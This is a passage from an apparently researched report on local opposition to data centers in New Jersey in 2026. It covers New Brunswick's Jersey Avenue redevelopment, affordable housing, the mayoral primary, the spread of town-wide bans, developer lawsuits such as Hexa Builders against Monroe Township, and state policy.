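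Governments can easily give away much of the benefit. Virginia's sales tax exemption saved data center companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the same audit commission. Vineland officials approved a tax exemption for DataOne as part of a five-year plan, even though the company says it will be one of the city's largest taxpayers. They had also approved a loan of nearly $6.2 million, which DataOne turned down after residents objected. Beyney said the city had lost about $450,000 in interest as a result. But the city also avoided the risk of lending to a company whose project has since faced fines, lawsuits and stop-work orders.

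The derelict Jersey Avenue site needed to be put back into use, but the data center would have taken up very little of the land, and the rest of the plan went ahead without the building. Reusing derelict land would be a much stronger argument for a data center on a contaminated site that nobody wanted for housing.

Hospitals and universities need computing, and several large institutions in New Brunswick might have rented space in the data center. But they would have gained little from having the servers on Jersey Avenue rather than elsewhere. A signal takes a fraction of a millisecond to travel 40 miles through optical fiber, and neighboring Piscataway already has a much larger data center. Without a named tenant, there is no good reason to think the building would have especially benefited local medicine or research.

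The data center would have brought New Brunswick small benefits, perhaps a million dollars a year for the city and a handful of jobs. The harms would probably also have been small if the developer had dealt with the noise. But a small benefit spread across the whole city is a weak argument to people who would have lived close enough to hear the fans at night.

### Whether poorer districts get the data centers

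Lauren, the Rutgers student, made an environmental justice argument to the council, with one claim about where developers put data centers and another about who can resist them or live with the consequences.

A 2020 New Jersey law defines a neighborhood as an "overburdened community" if at least 35 percent of its households have low incomes, at least 40 percent of its residents belong to minority groups, or at least 40 percent of its households have limited English. New Brunswick has a Hispanic majority, so the area around Jersey Avenue almost certainly qualifies. The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that opposes the project in Vineland, says that "overburdened residential communities" and farmland surround that site.

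The statute requires extra review for certain polluting facilities in these neighborhoods, including incinerators and major sources of air pollution. It does not list data centers. Vineland's generators could qualify as a major source because of their emissions, but a small data center in New Brunswick with a few backup generators very likely would not.

The evidence that developers prefer poor districts is weak. Northern Virginia has nearly 300 data centers, the largest concentration in the United States, and includes some of the richest counties in the country. Developers have also proposed large data centers in comfortable suburbs of Philadelphia, and East Greenwich is not a poor town. Developers look for power, fiber connections, land and favorable zoning, which they find in both rich and poor places.

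A better argument for Lauren's view is that redevelopment plans, like the one in New Brunswick, can allow a data center with very little public notice, and they apply to run-down land, which tends to be in poorer neighborhoods. In East Greenwich, by contrast, the land was zoned for housing, so American Tower needed a variance, a special exception that the applicant has to justify. This difference can leave residents of a poor neighborhood with less protection even if nobody singled them out.

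Opponents' resources matter too. In East Greenwich, opponents obtained the application documents, published a list of objections and supplied letters for residents to send. Their petition drew more than 5,800 signatures, and American Tower withdrew its application, according to Baxtel's *American Tower*, an industry directory entry. WHYY's *Fleisher* reported that the township had meanwhile approved a ban on data centers. In Vineland, few people commented before the first approval, and DataOne was already building by the time opponents organized.

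But income does not explain these outcomes well. The Inquirer reported that nearly 14 percent of Vineland's residents live below the poverty line, less than half the rate in New Brunswick, yet New Brunswick's opponents won. They had students and experienced organizers, and a public vote was still to come. A poor neighborhood without a university nearby might not have learned about the data center until construction began.

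## What happened to the site and in city politics

The protesters changed the plan for Jersey Avenue, but little had changed at the site by early December 2026. No site plan, new redeveloper or sale of the land had become public. In city politics, one of the protest's organizers ran against the mayor within four months of the vote and won 43 percent.

### The park, the apartments and the warehouses

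The adopted plan puts 660 apartments on the northern parcels, in buildings of up to four stories, and commercial buildings on the southern ones. The city expects the commercial side to have small-bay warehouses, which are divided into units that a start-up or contractor could afford to rent. Four acres of the site must become a public park.

Four acres is about three football fields, enough for a full-size soccer field and a playground. Kevin Contigo, the youth soccer coach, told the council that "the kids need it more than anything," Knapp reported. But the neighborhood would have to share the park with about 1,300 newcomers, assuming two people per apartment in the new buildings.

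The redeveloper would keep the land under the park and grant the public an easement to use it. An easement normally binds later owners, so a sale should not end the public's right to use the park. But its terms could let the owner set the opening hours or close a lawn for private events. Nobody has said who would pay for upkeep.

The park also depends on the rest of the project, because the redeveloper has to provide it. The 2020 plan required a park too, but nobody built anything.

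### The lot after the vote

Agence France-Presse found rubble on the site in April. Activists called the empty lot a trophy, according to the Manchester Times version of the story. Neighbors who wanted a park and cheaper apartments had less to celebrate.

The lack of news since then is weak evidence of trouble, because drawings for 660 apartments take months to prepare and a local filing can easily go unreported. Jersey Digs warned in February that it "could be years before work commences," given the site's history.

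The new plan makes the land easier to build on or sell. The unpaid $27.8 million loan comes to about $126,000 per apartment under the 2020 plan, which had 220 apartments, and about $42,000 under the new plan, which has 660. The 2020 plan also included offices that could have helped repay the loan, but after five years nobody had built them.

Dan Dominguez, the planning director, told the council that the city and the developer had already agreed on a long-term tax exemption in 2022. Such an agreement can last 30 years in New Jersey. For the 2020 version of the project, a payment in lieu of taxes set at 2 percent of the cost would have been about $3.4 million a year. Jersey Digs suggested that the exemption might finally allow the project to go ahead, since developers often depend on one.

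That may be optimistic. The city made the agreement for a project with a third as many apartments, before Amzak took over the land. Tax agreements of this kind normally cover a particular project and company, so the city will probably have to amend this one or negotiate another. Either would give the council some leverage over the developer and give residents another decision to watch.

### The dispute over affordable apartments

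Once the data center was cancelled, the main complaint at the February meeting was that only 10 percent of the apartments would be affordable. Speakers wanted 20 percent, or 132 apartments instead of 66.

The plan reserves the affordable apartments for households earning no more than 60 percent of the area's median income. The federal government calculates that median for a region that is much richer than New Brunswick because it includes the suburbs of three counties. The regional median for a family of four is roughly $150,000, so the limit is about $90,000 for a family of that size and would be about $72,000 for a couple. The median household in New Brunswick earned $65,810 in 2024, so a typical couple in the city could qualify.

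Under the same limit, an "affordable" apartment may be too expensive for the families Anne Norris had in mind when she told the council that 10 percent was not enough. By the usual standard, a household can afford to spend 30 percent of its income on rent and utilities. That is $2,250 a month for a family of four at the limit, but only about $825 for a family of four at the federal poverty line. Some of the apartments may rent for less than the maximum, but doubling the number of affordable apartments would still have helped working families with modest incomes more than the poorest residents.

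In a statement quoted by Magic 98.3, the city said that a primary objective of the project was "to provide workforce housing" for people who might not be able to afford the higher rents downtown. "Workforce housing" has no fixed income limit. Nine-tenths of the apartments would rent at market rates, which might well be lower than downtown rents but would not have to be.

City officials answered the demand for 20 percent partly by saying that New Brunswick had far exceeded its obligation to provide affordable housing. The obligation comes from a series of New Jersey court rulings, beginning in 1975, against towns that used zoning to keep poorer people out. It falls most heavily on suburbs with little cheap housing, so a city like New Brunswick can exceed it fairly easily. The obligation also doesn't measure how many residents need help with rent.

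The other answer was that the city already had more than 3,750 affordable or subsidized homes, about 22 percent of its housing, and that another 561 would raise the share to 25 percent. The first figure is impressive, but the forecast is a little generous because it seems to add the new homes to the affordable total without adding them to the city's total. Counting them in both gives about 24.5 percent, and the market-rate apartments on Jersey Avenue would lower that to about 24 percent. Only 10 percent of the project's homes would be affordable, so it would reduce the city's overall share.

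Need in the city is also high. At 2.5 people per home, 3,750 homes would house about 9,400 people. The poverty rate implies that at least 15,000 residents are poor, some of them students. *Homelessness and Programs to Address it in New Brunswick, NJ* (2024), a Rutgers report, found that renters occupied 82 percent of the city's homes and that community organizations had seen homelessness and insecure housing increase since before the pandemic.

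The Antioch Christian Church's redevelopment plan, which the council approved the same night, further weakens the city's first answer. According to Jersey Digs, the church intended to make 20 percent of its roughly 60 apartments affordable, with the same income limit. The city had exceeded its obligations regardless of the site, so this cannot explain why the church's project on Oliver Avenue had twice the affordable share of the one on Jersey Avenue. More likely, the church was willing to provide the apartments, while the city feared that a higher requirement would deter a developer on Jersey Avenue.

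That fear was reasonable, but the city could have backed it with figures. If market rents were $700 a month above the capped rents, another 66 affordable apartments would cost the owner about $550,000 a year. Whether the project could absorb that cost depends on construction costs, interest rates and the tax agreement. The city published no such calculation, so residents were left with an argument about legal obligations, although the project's finances were probably the real issue.

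Residents also complained that the city had told them about the plan too late. Removing the data center did not resolve this complaint, and in one way made the problem worse, because people at the hearing were commenting on a plan the council had changed a few minutes earlier. They should get more notice at the next stage, because a New Jersey developer with a large site plan usually has to write to property owners within 200 feet at least ten days before the planning board's hearing. Tenants may get no letter, though, and most New Brunswick residents rent.

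### The Democratic primary

Charlie Kratovil, the Food & Water Watch organizer, challenged Mayor James Cahill in the Democratic primary on 2 June and lost, 57 percent to 43. According to Seewald's election-night report, Kratovil received 1,089 votes, about 360 fewer than Cahill.

Cahill's three allies on the council also kept their seats. Rebecca Escobar finished first with 1,525 votes, more than the mayor received, and Petra Gaskins had 1,289. Matt Ferguson took the last seat with 1,189, only 88 votes ahead of Yori Mendez-Romero.

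No Republican filed to run in the 3 November general election, and Kamala Harris carried the city by 67 points in 2024, so Cahill almost certainly secured his tenth term in June.

Kratovil did much better than in 2018, when he lost the Democratic primary to Cahill by 77 percent to 23. At 2026 turnout, a gain of 20 points is about 500 votes. The data center may have helped him, since it was the best-known issue he had worked on that year and he used it to launch his campaign.

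But other things had changed since 2018. That year, most New Jersey counties, including New Brunswick's, printed the party's endorsed candidates in a single prominent row or column of the primary ballot. This design greatly helped incumbents like Cahill, and New Jersey abolished it in 2025. Kratovil was also better known by his third campaign, and some voters may simply have wanted a new mayor after 35 years.

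Cahill had also made it hard for opponents to use the data center against him. His own administration had asked the council to remove it, and all five members had voted to do so. Voters who hated the idea could have credited Kratovil for organizing against it or Cahill for listening. Cahill's public position was also hard to attack, because he made no commitments and named only criteria that few people would dispute. He told Agence France-Presse that the key considerations were energy use, environmental impact, the amount of land and the benefit to local residents.

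The people who voted in the June primary were also a different group from the crowd that filled City Hall in February. Many students who came to the protest had left town by primary day because Rutgers' spring semester had ended. About 2,500 people voted for mayor, less than 5 percent of the city's population.

Polls suggest that the protesters' view was popular. Hayes cites a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll in which 65 percent favored a ban on new data centers in New Jersey until new power plants are built. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 65 percent of Americans opposed having a data center in their own community. Neither poll shows that people would choose a mayor based on this issue, and answers to the question about power plants may have reflected anger about electricity prices as much as dislike of data centers.

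*Bayonne says no to new data centers* (Brodner, 2026) reports that Sharon Ashe-Nadrowski made a ban on data centers part of her platform in Bayonne, a city across a narrow strait from Staten Island, and signed one as mayor in August. Activists there had been demanding a ban since December 2025, so a candidate could still promise to deliver it. In New Brunswick, Kratovil was campaigning partly on a fight that residents had already won. This difference would explain a weaker effect in New Brunswick, but it doesn't show that the issue decided the election in Bayonne.

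The best local test of whether the data center won votes for Kratovil would be to compare neighborhoods. If it did, his gains since 2018 should have been largest around Jersey Avenue, after allowing for how many students live in each district. Nobody has published that comparison. The result does show that opposing the data center was not enough to unseat Cahill, and that he could still win after once allowing it in a draft plan.

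### No sign of a city-wide ban

New Brunswick does not seem to have followed the February decision with a citywide ban. New Jersey 101.5's *Massive AI data centers have popped up across NJ, sparking backlash* describes the city's action as a change to the Jersey Avenue redevelopment, but reports formal bans in other towns. ANJEC's *AI Data Centers*, a tracker kept by an association of local environmental commissions, lists six municipalities that have passed or proposed moratoriums, and New Brunswick is not among them.

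Neighboring North Brunswick and East Brunswick banned data centers in August. The Climate Revolution Action Network and Food & Water Watch worked on that campaign, according to InsiderNJ's *North Brunswick, East Brunswick, and Stafford Township Ban Data Centers*. Both groups had helped organize the New Brunswick protest, and they are quick to publicize their victories. They would surely have announced a full ban in New Brunswick, the city that made the campaign famous. No such announcement has surfaced, which suggests that the city has not passed one.

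Lists of bans can mislead on this point. ANJEC's total of 122 in late October includes "restrictions" as well as bans, so a city could appear on such a list for changing the rules at a single site.

A city-wide ban would add some protection, because without one the next redevelopment plan could allow data centers, as the Jersey Avenue draft did. In *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (Hayes, 2026), Ben Dziobek says the best thing a local government can do is pass a ban "before a proposal comes." On Jersey Avenue, the council acted after a developer had plans for a data center but before anyone had applied to build one. No proposal has become public elsewhere in the city, so the council could still pass a city-wide ban before one does.

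A city ban on data centers would probably not bind Rutgers, the institution most likely to want a large computing building in New Brunswick. In *Rutgers v. Piluso* (1972), a case about student housing in Piscataway, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the university is generally immune from local zoning. Rutgers has to act reasonably and consider local objections, but the city could not stop it from building a data center on its campus merely by removing data centers from the list of permitted uses.

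## Municipal bans across New Jersey and the lawsuits against them

New Brunswick removed data centers from the plan for one 22-acre site, but many other New Jersey towns banned them townwide. By early September 2026, activists had counted some kind of ban in 93 of the state's 564 municipalities, and developers had sued at least two of the 93.

### What a town-wide ban forbids

Monroe Township, in Gloucester County in southern New Jersey, adopted two ordinances restricting data centers on 22 April. *Ordinance O:20-2026* (2026) removed data centers from the redevelopment plan for one site, much as New Brunswick had done two months earlier. *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026) banned them throughout the township.

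The wider ban covers any facility whose main purpose is to store, manage and process electronic data. It has no minimum size, so the same wording in New Brunswick would have ruled out both the 27,000-square-foot building and a 300-megawatt AI campus. Server rooms inside hospitals, schools and factories are exempt, but only up to 2,000 square feet or 2 percent of the building's floor area, whichever is smaller. A 20,000-square-foot office could have a server room of up to 400 square feet, which is plenty for most businesses but might be tight for a research hospital.

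The ban applies to every zoning district and redevelopment area, "whether currently existing or hereafter created". In Monroe, unlike in New Brunswick, a redevelopment plan that listed data centers would therefore conflict with the ban. John Valentine, the first Monroe council member to turn against data centers, complained that the single-site measure was "removing it, not banning it" and that a later council could bring them back, Zaffarese reported. A later council could also repeal the town-wide ban by passing another ordinance, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

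A developer facing a ban can normally ask the zoning board for a use variance. In New Jersey, approval takes at least five votes on a seven-member board, and the developer has to show special reasons for an exception. Monroe tried to block these requests too, by making it a violation merely to apply for approval of a data center. Under its ordinance, each day a violation continues past the deadline for correcting it counts as a separate offense. The ban on applying looks hard to defend, because state law gives landowners the right to ask for a variance and a town cannot abolish that right.

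### Where the wording came from

Most towns seem to have based their bans on existing text. According to Hayes, the Climate Revolution Action Network and the Pinelands Alliance drafted ordinance language and shared it with dozens of local lawmakers. Ben Dziobek said their coalition helped with nearly 40 bans. He described a "feedback loop" in which one town passes an ordinance and a neighbor adopts the same text.

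Most of the wording is older than the coalition's version. Pinelands Alliance's *Model Ordinance Data Centers* (2026) is almost identical to a model ordinance from Warren County (2026), a rural county on the Pennsylvania border. Both misspell "designate" as "desiginate" in the title. The Pinelands version adds wildlife habitat to the list of things to protect, changes "rural character" to "character" and accommodates cities.

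James Kern, a Warren County commissioner, developed the county's model ordinance and sent it to all 22 municipalities in 2025. WRNJ Radio's *Warren County commissioner shares model ordinance on data center siting* described it as an advisory planning tool. Fourteen of the 22 had adopted an ordinance by September, and three others already had similar protections, according to Pinelands Alliance's *From Pinelands to Highlands* (2026).

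The short model ordinance defines a data center, adds data centers to the list of uses a town does not permit, and sends the ordinance to the planning board for review. Monroe copied the definition nearly word for word and added the exemption for server rooms, the penalty for applying, and a clause canceling any right to a data center under earlier approvals. The last two additions are the parts of its ordinance most open to challenge.

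Copying the model ban saves a small town time and money, but the reasons it gives may not apply there. Its preamble mentions data centers that use 3 to 5 million gallons of water a day or need 300 megawatts of electricity. Those are reasons to keep out very large data centers, but the ban covers data centers of every size. A preamble written for somewhere else also offers little analysis of the town itself. Beth McManus, a land-use planner who advises New Jersey towns, told Hayes that a town could lose in court if it banned data centers without first analyzing why they were wrong for that community.

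### How many towns, and how many proposals

The published counts rose quickly over the summer. 710 WOR's *Why Are More New Jersey Towns Pulling The Plug* (2026) reported twelve bans on 25 June. Neptune became the 25th town on 13 July, by the Climate Revolution Action Network's count (Knapp, *Neptune Township bans data centers and ICE detention facilities*, 2026). Insider NJ's *Jackson Becomes 38th New Jersey Town to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reported the 38th on 25 August, and the total was 93 on 2 September.

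Dziobek told Hayes that he had done some "deep research" and found many bans his group had missed, so the 55 bans added to the count in eight days included older ones. The earlier totals were therefore too low, perhaps by half, and do not reliably show when towns began passing bans or how quickly the bans spread.

The newest detailed figure comes from ANJEC, which on 28 October counted 122 bans or restrictions, covering about 22 percent of the state's municipalities. Councils had introduced another 13 but not passed them. Not every entry is a new ban, since ANJEC's table includes Hammonton with a note that its existing zoning does not permit data centers.

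Nobody has counted how many of these towns faced a real proposal. Developers had plans in at least five: Monroe, Montgomery, Andover, Bayonne and East Greenwich. Millville could be a sixth, since its ban followed online promotions for a 66-acre "Millville Energy & Data Center Campus". Those six make up 5 percent of the 122 towns. The true share is surely higher, because local proposals often go unreported, but most of the towns probably acted before anyone had asked to build.

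Asbury Park's mayor called opposing data centers "easy" because his 1.4-square-mile city has nowhere to put one. Chris Pollak, who introduced Jackson's ban, said nobody had been looking to build one there. The Jersey Vindicator reported that Monroe and Manchester were the only Pinelands municipalities that had changed their zoning to allow data centers. Most zoning ordinances list the uses a town allows and forbid the rest, so banning data centers where they were never listed changes the law only slightly.

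An explicit ban may still be useful because a developer could otherwise argue that a data center counts as light industry or a kind of warehouse. The ban settles that question before anyone spends money on it. But the total of 122 reflects how many councils wanted to take a position, and is a poor measure of how many data centers New Jersey lost.

### Jersey City, Bayonne and Cherry Hill

New Jersey's municipal data center bans differ considerably. Jersey City's applies only to its industrial district, where the council voted on 19 August to stop allowing new data centers and "cyber hotels". It does not affect the about five data centers already operating in downtown office buildings, according to HudPost's *Jersey City Council Bans Data Centers From Industrial Zones* (2026). The city's master plan recommended the change in 2020, long before the current protests, and officials argued that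 industrial land should go to employers who hire more people. The ban would be difficult to challenge in court because it is narrow and follows a six-year-old planning recommendation.

Bayonne removed data centers as a permitted use in every zoning category the same month. Its five-member council was unanimous, Brodner reported.

Cherry Hill, a large suburb of Philadelphia, also banned data centers throughout the township in July, with an exemption for small server rooms. No developer had approached the township. Its planner, Christopher Dochney, tied the ban to the master plan's goals of protecting natural resources, creating jobs and keeping Cherry Hill a "garden suburb". He said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cherry Hill joins a growing list of South Jersey municipalities* that a developer could still seek a use variance, generally the hardest land-use approval to get.

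Collingswood, another suburb nearby, went further and banned "computing nodes", small units that supply computing power to others. A company installs them at a home or shop and pays the owner. The usual arguments about size and noise hardly apply to a unit that fits beside a house, so the ban suggests that some opposition now extends beyond large buildings.

### Whether New Brunswick started the wave

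New Brunswick's decision was one of the earliest of these and by far the most famous, and most of the known bans came after it. Activists elsewhere asked the organizers for advice, but Agence France-Presse did not report how many did or whether any of them later won a ban.

The clearest link between the New Brunswick campaign and another town is in Monroe, where some of the same organizers were involved. More than 100 people came to Monroe's council meeting on 11 March, three weeks after the New Brunswick vote, and all but one council member still wanted to allow data centers. Officials then met several environmental groups, including the Climate Revolution Action Network and Food & Water Watch, which had both worked on the New Brunswick campaign. By 16 March the mayor had announced that he would remove data centers from the plan. Zaffarese, writing about Monroe, cited New Brunswick as proof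 that residents could stop a data center.

But Monroe's opponents were already organized. Residents objected at a planning board meeting on 8 January. That month Jonathan Duff, a law student who volunteers for the Pinelands Alliance, wrote to every council member and began drafting an ordinance with Valentine. Residents also worried about a repeat of Vineland.

Other towns had started early too. Bayonne's fight began in December 2025 over a proposed data center. Warren County's model ordinance dates from 2025. Pemberton Township, where a resident brought the council a draft, adopted its ban in February, according to the radio station WOBM. Ten days are required between readings, so the council must have introduced the ban by 18 February, before anyone outside New Brunswick had seen the video.

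North Brunswick and East Brunswick did not act until August, which also counts against the idea that New Brunswick set off the bans elsewhere. If its example had been decisive, these neighboring towns should have been among the first to follow, since their residents read the same local news and they shared some of the same activists.

New Brunswick also had no text for other towns to copy, because its council only removed data centers as a permitted use from one plan. Most of the later measures used existing wording to define data centers and ban them across a town.

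The protest probably gave a growing movement publicity and confidence, and some councils may have acted sooner because of it. But it is hard to name a ban that would not have happened without it. Rising electricity bills, Vineland and a ready-made ordinance would very likely have produced a similar wave of bans.

### What the polls found

The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll surveyed 1,004 New Jersey adults from 24 to 27 September 2026. It found that 72 percent of respondents opposed a data center in their own town or city and 21 percent were in favor. Strong opponents made up 54 percent of all respondents. The margin of error was 4.1 points, according to *Data centers in Jersey?* (Wildstein, 2026).

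Opposition fell only a little with distance. Sixty-four percent opposed a data center in a neighboring county, and 62 percent opposed one anywhere in New Jersey. Only a small minority of opponents evidently objected just to having one close by.

The result on costs and benefits is less reliable. People said by 55 percent to 11 that the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. They were asked to weigh jobs and tax revenue against electricity and water use and possible higher bills. Those are reasonable things to mention, but anyone who had not thought about data centers before would have heard the main arguments against them just before answering.

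Democrats were the least supportive, with 14 percent in favor of a data center in their hometown, compared with 34 percent of Republicans. Republican officials have still sponsored bans, including the one in Jackson. Among adults under 35, 73 percent opposed data centers anywhere in the state, which fits the young crowd in New Brunswick. Many of these opponents must use AI themselves, since 36 percent of all respondents said they deliberately used AI tools at least once a day.

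The Quinnipiac poll's national figure of 65 percent comes from a similar question about people's own communities. The comparison suggests that New Jersey is somewhat more hostile than the country, but not unusually so.

The Rutgers poll came after most of the bans, so it cannot show whether public opinion caused them or whether months of local campaigns had changed people's minds. The Fairleigh Dickinson poll found majority support for a temporary halt, and activists cited it in a letter to the governor in May, when only a few of the bans were known. Broad opposition therefore existed before the summer wave of bans.

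### Applications filed before the law changes

A council cannot always stop a project by changing the rules after a developer has applied. Until 2011, New Jersey courts generally applied the zoning in force on the day a board decided an application, so a town that disliked a proposal could rezone the land while the developer waited for a hearing. The legislature replaced that practice with the "time of application" rule, which requires a board to review and decide an application under the regulations in force when the developer submitted it. The only later provisions that apply are those relating to health and public safety.

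Almost every zoning ordinance has a sentence about protecting public health and safety, so a court would probably want more than that before applying the exception.

In *Dunbar Homes v. Zoning Board of Adjustment of Franklin Township* (2018), the developer Dunbar Homes had hurried to apply for permission to build apartments just before a less favorable ordinance took effect. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the earlier rules would apply only if the application included all the documents the town's rules required. Dunbar's did not, so the new ordinance applied.

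A project gains further protection once a planning board grants it preliminary site plan approval, because the town then generally cannot change the permitted use for that project for three years. This protection covers only the project the board approved. McKillop (2026) advises clients in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* that approvals for one use do not carry over to another.

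Cherry Hill's mayor, David Fleisher, gave this rule as his reason for acting early. He said that in some towns, "by the time an application is submitted, legally it might be too late".

### Hexa Builders and Monroe Township

The best-known test of these limits is a $300 million lawsuit against Monroe Township by Hexa Builders, a Princeton developer. Hexa bought about 170 acres of farmland in the township in 2022 for $5 million. The case depends on the order of events, which McKillop sets out.

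| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The council amends the site's redevelopment plan to allow data centers |
| September 2025 | Hexa applies to build two warehouses |
| 8 January 2026 | The planning board approves the warehouses |
| 25 March 2026 | The council introduces an ordinance removing data centers from the plan |
| 8 April 2026 | The council introduces the town-wide ban, and Hexa applies to turn one warehouse into a data center |
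| 22 April 2026 | The council adopts both ordinances |
| 12 May 2026 | The planning board finds Hexa's new application incomplete |
| 13 May 2026 | Both ordinances take effect |
| 5 June 2026 | Hexa sues |

Monroe had approved two warehouses with a total area of 1.6 million square feet. Hexa wanted to convert the larger one, of about 1.1 million square feet, into a data center. Some reports incorrectly say that Monroe had already approved a 1.6-million-square-foot data center.

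The plan allowed data centers from March 2025, but few residents seem to have noticed until January 2026. If Hexa had submitted a complete application for a data center during those months, it would have locked in the favorable rules. It applied for warehouses instead, and by the time it asked for a data center, the council had started to repeal the permission.

Hexa's application arrived two weeks before the council adopted the ban, so the time of application rule could still protect it if the application was complete. The township says it was not. The land is in the Pinelands, where state rules bar a local board from treating an application as complete without a Certificate of Filing from the state's Pinelands Commission. Hexa admits that it got no new certificate for the data center but argues that the one for the warehouses was enough.

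Much of a $300 million case may depend on that one document. A data center uses far more electricity than a warehouse, and possibly more water, so it seems natural that the commission would want to review the change. But the buildings would have stood on the same land, and because the board ruled the day before the ban took effect, a court might find that it used a technicality to stall the project until then.

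#### The claims and the defense

The most unusual of Hexa's 20 claims is that the ban violates the First Amendment, because data centers carry emails, text messages and social media and are therefore "a medium of expression". Ronald Chen, a constitutional scholar at Rutgers Law School, thought this argument unlikely to succeed. He told Janoski (2026), in *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*, that a data center does not speak or generate content, and that protecting everything that helps people communicate "would make local government impossible". The township similarly argues that it regulated a kind of building, regardless of what messages might pass through it. This is the better view, because if Hexa were right, a town could hardly refuse a cell tower or a power line.

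Hexa also argues that Monroe denied it equal protection by treating data centers worse than warehouses and other businesses that use a lot of water. Hexa's lawyer, Jim Maley, complained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026) that nobody had given scientific reasons for the ban and that "everybody's doing it". But courts usually require only a rational basis for treating two kinds of business differently, and a data center's electrical equipment and constant cooling easily provide one. The township also says Hexa has not identified any similar project that the township treated better.

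Hexa also accuses the township of impairing a contract and violating New Jersey's "square corners" doctrine, which requires governments to deal fairly with the people they regulate. The township replies that no contract promised Hexa a data center.

The fairness claim also concerns how the township arrived at its ban. In January, the council asked the planning board to write standards for data centers. Monroe Township's *Draft Ordinance* (2026), which was on the agenda for 11 March, included noise standards and requirements to use closed-loop cooling and hide rooftop equipment from neighbors. Hexa says it was ready to comply, but the council dropped the standards and chose a ban. According to the lawsuit, Mayor Gregory Wolfe said on 25 March that the township would "deny any applications for that use" even before it had an ordinance in place. A promise to reject applications before seeing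 them would make it harder for the township's lawyers to argue that the board judged Hexa's application on its merits.

A council does not break the law merely by changing course because voters object. Councils often do this, and New Brunswick's did it in two weeks. McKillop advises towns to make sure the record shows planning reasons as well as public anger. Monroe's ordinance lists several planning reasons, including noise, the size of the buildings and the difficulty of reusing them.

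Hexa's state-law claims look stronger than its constitutional ones, and its legal tactics are consistent with that. Hexa filed in state court, but the township moved the case to federal court in July and asked for its dismissal. Maley then asked the judge to send most of the case back, arguing that state courts know more about land-use law and that a loss on those claims would hurt the federal ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026).

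The $300 million is Hexa's estimate of what the project would have been worth, 60 times what the company paid for the land. The data center had no tenant. When a developer wins a zoning case in New Jersey, the court usually orders the town to reconsider the application or sets aside the ordinance, and it rarely awards large damages. The figure can still frighten town officials, whatever a court decides.

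In November the case was still in federal court in Camden, where the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed a brief against the free-speech claim. EPIC, a privacy organization that signed the brief, says the Pinelands Alliance signed it too. As of early December, there was no known ruling on the requests to dismiss the case or return it to state court.

### Montgomery, Andover and the towns without a proposal

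The case in Montgomery Township, in Somerset County, may be simpler. E. Kahn Development had bought land there and had an application for a data center pending when the township passed its ban. The company is also suing for $300 million, Hayes reported on 2 December. If its application was complete, the time-of-application rule should help the company more than it helps Hexa.

In Andover, in northern New Jersey, officials had planned to allow a data center on an industrial site until residents berated them in meetings that went viral. *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) quotes Mayor Tom Walsh as saying he had been "naive" about the reaction. National Land Developers sued in July. According to Insider NJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover*, the company never formally served the suit on the township, and the property's owner said it intended to build warehouses.

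Monroe may also get warehouses, since the ban left Hexa's approval for them in place. Valentine had first supported a data center because he heard that it would employ perhaps 20 people, while a huge warehouse would bring 700 or 800 trucks around the clock. Zaffarese cited a 2026 survey by Harvard and MIT, which found that more people would prefer a warehouse in their town than a data center.

Courts elsewhere have also examined what a developer had done before the rules changed. A North Carolina judge exempted a developer from a county's one-year halt on new data centers because it had already spent $11 million on its plans, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a similar challenge, partly because the developer had been inconsistent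 about its property interest. Neither decision binds a New Jersey court.

Stephen Steglik, the mayor of Mount Laurel, fears that bans could draw lawsuits even where nobody has proposed a data center. He called bans "irresponsible" and other towns' votes "theater", and said that municipalities "technically cannot ban specific types of industry". He and his running mate had received $6,500 from an engineering firm that works on data centers, though he said the firm had not approached the township about building one.

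His legal claim is too broad. In *Duffcon Concrete Products v. Borough of Cresskill* (1949), the New Jersey Supreme Court let Cresskill, a small residential borough, exclude heavy industry entirely, partly because the surrounding region had better places for it. Cresskill has now banned data centers too.

Dziobek answers that developers have sued only towns that acted after a project was under way. The known cases support him, but partly because a developer has little reason to sue a town where it never wanted to build. Older bans will face a harder test when a company finds a suitable site in a town that has one. The reasoning in *Duffcon* could also become less helpful to towns as bans spread, because a town can't easily point to better places in the region if those places have all banned data centers too.

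### The Princeton Nurseries data center

In South Brunswick, about a dozen miles down Route 1 from New Brunswick, opponents of a data center organized late. A developer is building the 341,000-square-foot facility on the former Princeton Nurseries property, which once belonged to Princeton University. The project won approval in 2025, and construction had begun by the time The Daily Princetonian's *‘You were supposed to protect us from this’* (2026) described a growing backlash on 7 October.

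The South Brunswick building has more than 12 times the floor area of the one New Brunswick rejected. Its draft air permit covers 12 diesel generators of 3,620 kilowatts each, or 43 megawatts in total, according to Climate Revolution Action Network's *Stop the South Brunswick Data Center*. Operators install spare generators, so the data center may draw much less than that, but it would still use several times as much power as any data center likely to have been built on Jersey Avenue.

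A ban in South Brunswick now would not stop the project. Final approval normally protects a project from zoning changes for at least two years, and a lawfully constructed building can usually stay in use after the rules change. The Climate Revolution Action Network therefore focused on the air permit and urged residents to write to the state's Department of Environmental Protection by 9 November, a deadline that a state senator had helped to extend.

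This gives opponents far fewer grounds to object. The department decides whether the generators meet pollution rules, and it has no power to reject a data center because residents would prefer a park. It could demand cleaner engines or limit their operating hours. Even if it refused the permit, the developer could reapply with different equipment.

The same group fought both data centers, in the same county and the same year. It helped defeat a small one that might never have been built, but was left to dispute the exhaust from a much larger one. The outcomes differed because New Brunswick residents found out while the council still had a vote to take, and had little to do with which building would do more harm.

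That gives other towns a good reason to act before a developer arrives. But a council that bans data centers in advance does so without knowing a specific project's size, cooling method or tax revenue.

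## State rules, moratoriums and the effect on AI construction

New Jersey's state government lets towns decide whether to ban data centers and regulates the ones that open. On 27 May 2026, Governor Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat who campaigned on energy costs, announced a plan that covered electricity rates, disclosure, jobs and benefits for host towns. By 27 August she had signed three laws on data centers, and her administration had sent guidance to municipalities.

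Most of these measures would have had little effect on the New Brunswick building, which would probably have drawn between 3 and 8 megawatts. They also do not change the weak notice rules for redevelopment plans.
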